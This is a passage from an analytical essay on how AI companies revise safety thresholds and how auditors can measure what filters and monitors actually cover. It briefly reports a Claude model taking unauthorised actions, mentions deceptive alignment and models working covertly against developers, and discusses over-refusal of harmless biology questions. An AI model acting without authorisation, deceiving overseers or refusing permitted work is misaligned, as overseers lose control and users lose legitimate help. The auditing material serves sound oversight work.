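That phrase could mean that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic ruled out the second reading, under which the threshold is easier to meet because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. The rough median estimate for Opus 4.6 had been a doubling of productivity, so under the second reading Anthropic would have had a hard time saying that the model was below the threshold.

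Version 3.4 made the test stricter in one respect. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 10 points a year on an invented scale, but a chip shortage has lowered the expected rate without AI to 6. If AI raises progress to 12, that is double the expected rate but not double the earlier record, so progress would have to reach 20 to meet the threshold.

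Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of a runaway process, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may simply continue. The reasoning is consistent, but it means AI could account for half of progress without meeting the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. That version also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, which makes the test easier to meet.

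That last provision became relevant on November 10, when Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A threshold that depends on a whole company's pace is met by the company rather than by individual models, so counting how many models have crossed it makes little sense.

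Until May 2026, the novel weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now covers models that a well-resourced team could use instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team would have to be able to use the model for the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it.

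*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, considers this a narrowing, because a model might help in ways that don't replace an expert. That seems right about the kind of help, since the old "significantly help" is a lower bar than the new "functionally substitute". But Anthropic also lowered the severity bar, from damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording therefore adds models that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. It drops models that greatly speed up a team that already has its specialist and is working on something far worse. Nobody has published how many models fall into each group.

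Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy laid out AI Safety Levels in advance, each with stronger protections than the last. Anthropic found lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now uses the levels only to describe safeguards it already has. For future models, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should address.

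The old policy also implied a pause, since Anthropic described it in version 2.2 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 moved the strongest safeguards, including protection of the weights against theft by state-level attackers, into a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

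Anthropic has kept part of its commitment to pause. It will delay development if it has a model that meets the research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can show it has contained the risk, and that Anthropic's own protections are weaker. These conditions are narrow and may rarely be met, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either applies.

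### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, scored models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. By early 2025, GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 were all rated Medium, so the rating no longer distinguished between the company's leading models.

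OpenAI's April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical thresholds. It tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, and left persuasion to the company's usage rules. This narrowed the range of subjects covered, but no model lost an active safeguard when persuasion was removed, because OpenAI had not rated any model High in it. Biology still had a High threshold, but OpenAI rewrote the definitions at the same time, so it is difficult to tell whether High became easier or harder to reach.

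OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which seems not to have changed what the High and Critical levels cover, since OpenAI still used both to rate the GPT-6 models in September.

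Google DeepMind set its first critical capability levels in May 2024, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. In February 2025 it replaced those numbers with a promise of regular testing, so outsiders can't tell whether Google now tests more models or fewer. It also added levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model works against human control while appearing to cooperate. In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The two subjects overlap heavily, and nothing about the technology explains the companies' opposite decisions.

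In February 2025, a year before Anthropic did so, Google made some of its commitments conditional. It described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on what other companies did. This drew much less attention than Anthropic's change, probably because fewer people had believed that Google would pause.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

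Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, gave the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that if one careful company stops, others carry on and the least careful set the pace. He also argues that the old policy made honest assessment harder. Declaring that a model had crossed AI R&D-5, or the matching threshold for weapons, would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, because nobody knew how to protect model weights against the best-funded states in the time available. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He felt that pressure himself, but doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

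Takáts's reporting rule for banks, b × i × F > c, also fits an AI company, except that declaring a threshold crossed may cost far more than filing a report. Let b be the chance that the model has crossed, i the chance that outsiders would find out, F what being caught would cost, and c the cost of declaring. Suppose that F is $5 billion and i is 20%, so that i × F is $1 billion. If declaring means a pause that costs $10 billion, the company gains by keeping quiet even when it is certain that the model has crossed. If declaring means $50 million worth of reports and outside reviews, it gains by declaring as soon as b passes 5%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

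Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model required it. The safeguards were nearly ready by then, and the company could still sell the product. Karnofsky considers the jailbreak protections a partial success because the policy got many teams to work on something they might otherwise have left to each other. Teams felt no such urgency about ASL-4 because its goals looked out of reach.

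Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone into acting. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and despite a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it couldn't show that the risk was low either. He calls this a "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time. He argues that a company that stops work during this period will mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

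The incentive argument is sound, but it also supports remedies other than Anthropic's. A regulator or an independent reviewer, rather than the company that bears the consequences, could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Better outside access would raise i. Anthropic lowered c, but a threshold that is easier to declare crossed also has less effect once that happens.

Later events partly support Karnofsky. Less than nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic declared the research threshold met, which might have led to a pause under the old rules. But it did so in a prospectus, where leaving out a material risk can bring lawsuits, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the declaration. The declaration may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the declaration, agrees that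 the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic then paused some releases even though it had no binding commitment to do so. On November 30 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Earlier in the year it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow it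 down and presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. Nobody could have predicted from the policy when Anthropic would pause, and nobody can tell from it when a pause has to continue.

### A broken promise?

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop. Some critics recall Anthropic employees telling them to hold the company to this commitment rather than to its vaguer assurances. On that view, the company gained trust, and perhaps recruits, from a promise that it withdrew when keeping it began to look burdensome.

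The commitment to pause always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is a far more ordinary event. By late 2024, the exemption could have covered most of the situations in which a pause would have hurt Anthropic. But the exemption was in a footnote and the commitment was in the opening sentence, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression this gave.

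Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, at first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more favourably. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They weigh these concerns against the Risk Reports, which cover internal models, and the fact that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. They would also rather the company state honestly what it will do than make a commitment it would not have kept.

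That preference is justified only if the commitment was empty, which nobody can check now. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even before the change. Still, Anthropic gave up whatever restraint the commitment provided, along with the distortions. Even a promise that a company would probably break can restrain it a little, because breaking it is embarrassing and somebody has to explain why.

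### Telling a correction from a retreat

Companies will have to rewrite thresholds because the first ones were guesses about models that did not yet exist. Three questions help to tell whether a company is fixing a threshold or evading it. Did it make the change before or after a model came close to the threshold? Did it publish a reason? Did the safeguards stay in place?

| Change | A model near the line? | Reason published? | Safeguards kept? |
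|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders excluded from ASL-3, May 2025 | Yes, eight days before Opus 4 | Yes | Narrowed |
| Persuasion dropped by OpenAI, April 2025 | None rated High | Yes | Moved to usage rules |
| AI R&D-4 dropped, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through Risk Reports |
| Implied pause dropped, February 2026 | Expected within about two years | Yes, at length | Current ones yes, future ones no |
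| Novel-weapons threshold, May 2026 | Probably, two weeks before Fable 5 | Briefly | Yes, and the biology filter grew |
| Research threshold, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes; declared met in November |

Timing is the weakest evidence of the three, because a company often finds out that a threshold is badly worded only when it first has to apply it. In March 2025 Anthropic committed to reviewing all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, so some late changes are planned. But a late change should meet a higher standard. thezvi argues that companies should sometimes accept real disadvantages from following a rule they have come to think is silly, since they agreed to it in advance to bind themselves in exactly that situation. He expects them instead to rewrite any threshold crossed by a model that seems harmless, and to treat a dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even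 if it technically has not.

A company's published reason for a change may be incomplete. When Anthropic excluded insiders, it said its main worry was large numbers of people getting past the filters, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. Karnofsky later added that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. Both reasons can be true, but the second is as much a reason to delay a launch as to change the standard. Of the changes in the table, the exclusion of insiders looks most like a retreat. The removal of the AI R&D-4 threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic dropped a promise to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk, just as it was struggling to show that the promise didn't yet apply. However, it now reports on more models.

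The change to the novel-weapons threshold, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses, looks badly timed, but it looks better in light of the safeguards. Whatever the new wording did to coverage on paper, Fable 5 reached the public with far more of biology blocked than any earlier model.

Comparing policy texts can't show whether safeguards stayed in place. Every version of Anthropic's policy since 2025 has kept the ASL-3 filters for weapons questions. Yet the same August report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, and the policy allows exemptions for trusted users.

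## How to audit what a trigger covers

An auditor at Anthropic could have found the unfiltered contractor exchanges by checking a few hundred random conversations from the company's logs. The auditor would have missed them by sampling only the public's conversations, so the result depends heavily on which conversations the sample is drawn from.

### The procedure

1. Write down the nominal scope, using the trigger's own text, and ask its authors what share of cases they expect it to catch.
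2. Fix several domains, and define each without using the trigger. For a biology filter, they might be all sessions, working biologists' sessions, students' sessions and contractors' sessions.
3. Draw a random sample from each domain.
4. Record whether the trigger fired on each sampled case, and whether an exemption switched it off.
5. Have experts who don't know whether the trigger fired label each case harmful or harmless.
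6. Report coverage and both error rates for each domain, with intervals that show how far chance could have moved them.
7. Repeat the audit after every change to the rule, the model or the user base.

The auditor should choose the domains before looking at the results. Otherwise, people can pick whichever domain gives the figure they want. A company can report that the trigger covers 4% of all sessions, while its critics report that it covers 95% of biology sessions. If the trigger is an exemption, one of the domains should be the cases that the safeguard would have caught without it.

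Experts reviewing a question shouldn't know whether a filter blocked it, because they will probably look harder for something wrong if they know it did. They should record whether the question is harmful separately from whether it falls within the rule's written scope. Anthropic counts a block on dual-use biology as correct, so an audit with only one label would either repeat the company's definition or ignore it.

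### How many cases to read

If a trigger has coverage c, the chance that it fires on none of n random cases is (1 − c)^n. For 1% coverage and 300 cases, that chance is 4.9%. An auditor who finds no firings in 300 random cases can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that coverage is below about 1%. The upper limit after n cases with no firings is roughly 3/n, so showing that coverage is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

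If the trigger fires on 285 of 300 cases, the estimate is 95%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 92% to 97%. (Auditors who calculate intervals this way will capture the true value about 95% of the time.) The margin on either side is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of sampled cases on which the trigger fired. Four times as many cases halve the margin. Many disputes need far less precision. If a company calls its filter narrow and 28 of 30 randomly chosen biology sessions set it off, the interval is already 79% to 98%.

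These figures assume independent cases, but sessions from one user tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes m sessions and the correlation between them is r, then n sessions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 10 sessions from each of 30 users and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 sessions are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. The auditor can avoid this by taking one session from each of 300 users, but the result then describes the average user, and heavy users may have a very different experience.

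### Rare subjects and rarer harm

Suppose a company has a million sessions a month, in the same proportions as the invented log used earlier: 3% concern biology, 0.05% are harmful, and the filter fires on 4%. If the log records every firing, the auditor can find the 4% by counting. The auditor needs a sample only for questions that require somebody to read the session, such as whether it concerns biology or whether the user is planning harm.

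A random sample of 300 from all sessions contains about nine on biology. Even if the filter fires on all nine, the auditor can say only that its coverage of biology is above about 72%. Collecting 300 biology sessions this way would mean reading 10,000. The auditor can read far fewer sessions by having a separate model label every session by subject, then drawing 300 from those it labels as biology. The auditor should also read some of the other sessions, because any biology sessions that the labelling model missed probably don't look much like biology, and the filter may miss them too.

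The 300 biology sessions also give a good estimate of the false-positive rate, because nearly all of them are harmless. They are almost useless for estimating the false-negative rate, because only 500 of the company's million sessions are harmful. Even if the auditor read 3,000 sessions on which the filter did not fire and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of the 960,000 such sessions could still be harmful. That is 960 sessions, which is more than the 500 harmful sessions in the whole million.

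To measure how often the trigger misses harmful cases, the auditor has to plant some, as Anthropic did when it slipped dangerous commands into its testers' approval prompts. If the trigger misses 15 of 300 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 3% to 8%. That rate applies only to the kinds of attack the auditor thought of, and a real attacker may use others that the trigger misses more often.

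Even rare labelling mistakes can badly distort the measured false-negative rate. In the original log of 10,000 sessions, five were harmful and the filter caught all five. Suppose the experts wrongly label 1% of the harmless sessions as harmful. That adds about 100 sessions, and the filter will have fired on about four of them. The audit would then count 105 harmful sessions with nine caught, giving a false-negative rate of 91% even though the filter missed no harmful sessions. A second expert should therefore check every session that the first labels harmful.

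### Comparing rules before and after a change

Coverage can change because the company rewrote the rule or because different people started using the product. An auditor who keeps the old sample can separate these causes by running the old and new rules on both the old and new samples.

| Coverage (invented numbers) | Last year's sessions | This year's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 4% | 6% |
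| New rule | 2% | 3% |

A company with these results could truthfully announce that coverage had fallen from 4% to 3%. But the new rule fires half as often as the old one on either year's sessions, and users have moved towards subjects that it blocks. If that shift continues, coverage could be back at 4% within a year or so, even if the rule doesn't change again.

A company can measure a new rule before it affects anyone by applying it to live traffic and recording each firing without taking action. Suppose the company expects the rule to fire on 1% of sessions, but in a test of a million sessions it fires on 40,000, or 4%. The company can then read a few hundred of those cases and fix the rule before enforcing it.

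The silent run also shows how much the new rule overlaps with existing ones. If 35,000 of the 40,000 sessions already set off another rule, the new one adds only 0.5 percentage points to total coverage.

A silent run doesn't show how users and agents would react to enforcement. Users would rephrase, retry or leave, and an agent might try the same action five ways. A silent run also doesn't protect anyone. If the new rule replaces an old one, the company can avoid this gap in protection by enforcing the old rule during the silent run. But where the old rule cuts a conversation short, the company can test the new rule only on what the user had already typed.

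### Tests that need no logs

Outsiders can test a trigger by sending it pairs of prompts, one on each side of a stated boundary. Since September, Anthropic has let anyone use Fable to look for flaws in source code but not to write exploits. A tester could submit the same code twice, asking once for the flaw and once for the flaw plus a working exploit. If the filter blocks both requests, it covers more than the stated boundary, and if it allows both, it covers less.

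A second set of pairs can differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the filter. If a question about booking a vaccination passes but the same question with the virus's name added doesn't, the filter is reacting to the name. Each prompt needs a fresh conversation with memory switched off, because the Fable filters also read memory and earlier messages. The method works only if the product shows when a filter has fired, so it would have helped little with the hidden filter Fable 5 had at launch.

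Paired prompts show where a trigger's boundary lies, but they can't measure its coverage, because the tester chose the pairs and nobody outside the company knows how often real users send similar prompts.

Refusal benchmarks apply the idea on a larger scale. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, contains 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then a panel of models removed any that seemed harmful. About 1,000 of the prompts, which several leading models had refused, form a hard subset. Another 600 prompts are harmful, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

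A filter's score on a benchmark of prompts chosen because they were blocked or refused doesn't measure how much ordinary use it blocks. Suppose a filter blocks one in a thousand ordinary questions, and a benchmark consists of the 1,000 it blocked out of a million. The filter would score 100% on that benchmark. OR-Bench's hard subset has the same bias to a lesser degree, since its prompts were chosen because other models had refused them.

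Public test sets also lose value as developers train on them. A panel of general-purpose models may misjudge what is harmless in a specialist field such as virology. When a filter fires and a company's system falls back to a weaker model, a benchmark that looks for refusals will count that model's helpful answer as a success.

### Four triggers on paper

Someone without logs or test prompts can still read the frameworks and check how each trigger is set up. The table lists one main trigger from each of four companies.

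| Company | Condition | Domain | Who decides | Firing rate in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks | Anthropic, which aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports | None |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Models covered by Californian or EU law that OpenAI has released, and in some cases internal use | OpenAI, by "holistic judgment" | None |
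| Google DeepMind | The model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment | Models that Google tests under its framework | Google | None, though it has disclosed individual alerts |
| xAI | The user's prompt demonstrates intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction | All user prompts | xAI's models and filters, one prompt at a time | None |

In every row, the company that would be burdened by the trigger also decides whether it has fired. For the first three rows, outsiders can calculate how often the trigger fires by counting the ratings in published system cards. For example, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in biology, so coverage for that family is 100%. Nobody outside xAI can calculate the equivalent rate for prompts.

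OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, applies two triggers in sequence. It covers only models that meet legal definitions, which rely on compute thresholds, and then sorts those models into risk tiers by capability. The older *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can cover a small but capable model that the newer framework leaves out.

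Because OpenAI's condition uses a 2021 baseline, a model's help counts even if every competing model now offers the same help. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a similar baseline, comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines widen coverage over time, much as fixed compute thresholds do, because almost every competent model will eventually be well ahead of what people had in 2021. The wider coverage is worth accepting because, if the baseline moved with the market, each company could justify its own model by pointing to the others' models, and the risk could rise without any model crossing the threshold.

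xAI's condition sounds the narrowest of the four, since few people reveal an intention to build a weapon. But the same document, the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, also describes training models to decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Dual-use activity includes a great deal of honest research. The document also lists classifiers for when users ask about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and a classifier that looks for topics will catch many more people than one that looks for intent.

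The previous version suggests how wide the topics could be. xAI (2025) described filters for "narrow topics" in biology and chemistry, then listed methods for sampling pathogens from animals, genetic manipulation of animal-infecting pathogens, and measurements of how viruses interact with cells. Read literally, the list covers a vet's question about how to swab a sick cow. xAI may well have applied it less literally, but readers can't tell without knowing how often the filters fired.

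### xAI's limit of one answer in twenty

The December 2025 framework also set a numerical limit on a filter's errors, which is rare in these documents. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to develop an internal benchmark of benign and restricted biology and chemistry questions. Before releasing a system, xAI required that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

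Whoever writes the test questions can largely determine whether a system passes. If a filter lets through 2% of blunt requests and 40% of carefully disguised ones, its overall rate on a test depends on how many of each the test includes.

| Test set (invented numbers) | Share answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95 blunt questions, 5 disguised | 3.9% | Pass |
| 80 blunt questions, 20 disguised | 9.6% | Fail |

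The filter is identical in both rows. It fails once disguised questions make up more than about 8% of the set, but xAI's framework didn't specify a proportion. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version of the framework, notes that xAI didn't report whether it had met the limit. It also notes that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which could change the result even more.

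Passing would also mean less than it appears to. If a filter answers 5% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 different questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. (Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.)

The more serious gap for coverage is that xAI set no limit on how many of the benchmark's benign questions the filter could block. A filter that blocked every biology question would have earned a perfect score, because none of the restricted questions would have been answered. If xAI had also required answers to, say, at least 19 of 20 benign questions, the benchmark would have tested whether the filter was as narrow as xAI described it.

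The June 2026 framework drops the 1-in-20 limit and puts no number in its place. The old limit was weak, but it gave critics something definite to ask about. The framework also drops a limit on dishonesty, which required models to answer dishonestly less than half the time on a public test called MASK. xAI now promises to apply acceptance criteria with "a margin of security", but it doesn't publish the criteria. The document doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and it is much easier to prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that it misjudged a margin.

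### What framework scores measure

Vague commitments are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

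No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, the obvious people to carry out the procedure described above.

These scores can't measure coverage, because they are based on what companies have written rather than what their systems do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Their method comes closest to measuring coverage with the "key control indicator", a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. A company could define one as the share of weapons questions that its filter stops, but a filter that blocked every biology question would score very well on it. To capture coverage,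 the criteria would have to include a matching indicator for harmless cases.

Anthropic again came first in a later outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company could rank high in either assessment and still have a filter that fires on nearly everything.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have had access to the kind of records a coverage audit needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

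In one of METR's first reports, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still freely share their main conclusions about risk, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

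That explanation did not satisfy the chair of the House of Commons committee that covers business and science. The chair asked for the unredacted report, and Anthropic declined. In a December 4 letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again for a copy in confidence and set a deadline of December 11.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit that will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six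 weeks, describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

The terms differ by assessor. Transluce gets a few models, their raw reasoning and many transcripts from past training and test runs. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact other non-public information. But Transluce will list the access requests OpenAI refused, and the board committee that oversees safety will receive the full report. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently.

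These arrangements would let outside evaluators calculate some firing rates. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will have the misalignment monitoring records for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will see monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Either could calculate how often the monitor fired on the cases it was given, and METR could also look for misbehaviour the monitor missed. Before calculating a rate, an auditor should check whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments, a question raised in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). If a monitor flags 0.06% of the tasks it checks, that figure excludes any tasks it never receives.

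The first OpenAI assessments cover models during training and internal use, not the filters that customers encounter. METR's access at Anthropic is probably broad enough to include such filters, but its two November reports are about AI's effect on research. No evaluator has yet published the share of biology questions that a filter blocks.

The reasons companies give for redaction apply only weakly to such a figure. The share of virology questions that Fable sends to a weaker model would not help a competitor train a better model. It might embarrass the company, but Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. An evaluator would therefore have a good case for publishing a filter's coverage, if the filter was within the evaluation's scope.

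### Rules that keep coverage visible

An audit finds a trigger that has spread, but companies can also design triggers so that they notice sooner.

Before a rule takes effect, the company should **record how often it expects the rule to fire** in each domain. With a forecast of "under 5% of all sessions and about 95% of biology sessions", biologists would have known what to expect from Fable 5 on the day it launched. For a capability threshold, the company could predict how many of its next five models will cross it. A relative compute threshold already implies such a prediction. A company can protect itself by guessing high, but a forecast of 95% would at least lead people to debate whether the rule should cover that much.

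A more serious objection is that published rates could help attackers. If a company disclosed that its filter missed 2% of harmful virology requests and 20% of harmful toxicology requests, an attacker would know to try toxicology first. Companies therefore have a good reason to give miss rates only to evaluators. The same concern is a weak reason to withhold how often the filter triggers on harmless questions, since anyone with an account can get a fair estimate by sending 30 of them. A low rate does suggest that the filter may be lenient in that area, so a company could reasonably publish rates for whole subjects but not for every topic within them.

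**A company can set an alarm for when a rule fires more often than expected.** Suppose it expects a rule to fire on 4% of sessions and checks 10,000 sessions a day. Chance typically moves the daily figure by about 0.2 percentage points, so an alarm at 4.6%, three times that far above the expected rate, would go off by chance about once in two years. With 100 such rules, the company would get a false alarm about once a week, which is few enough to investigate.

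The firing rate may also rise because an attack is under way and the trigger is correctly catching it. If the alarm automatically loosened the rule, an attacker could weaken the filter by flooding it with suspicious requests. The alarm should therefore only prompt someone to read a sample of recent firings. A second alarm for unusually low rates would help catch exemptions that have spread to too many cases.

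**If a rule has an expiry date**, the company must review its coverage to decide whether to renew it, and the renewal notice can include the latest figures. This would have suited Fable 5's launch filter, which Anthropic defended as a stopgap. However, a busy team could forget to renew a filter that is stopping weapons requests.

Restrictions and exemptions therefore need different defaults for when a review is missed. A restriction should stay in force, and the company should disclose that the review is late, whereas an exemption should end. For example, a coding agent could drop an allow-rule after 90 days unless the user confirms it. Users would then see more approval prompts, which could push them back to broad rules, so it makes sense to apply this first to rules that allow any code to run and leave narrow ones alone.
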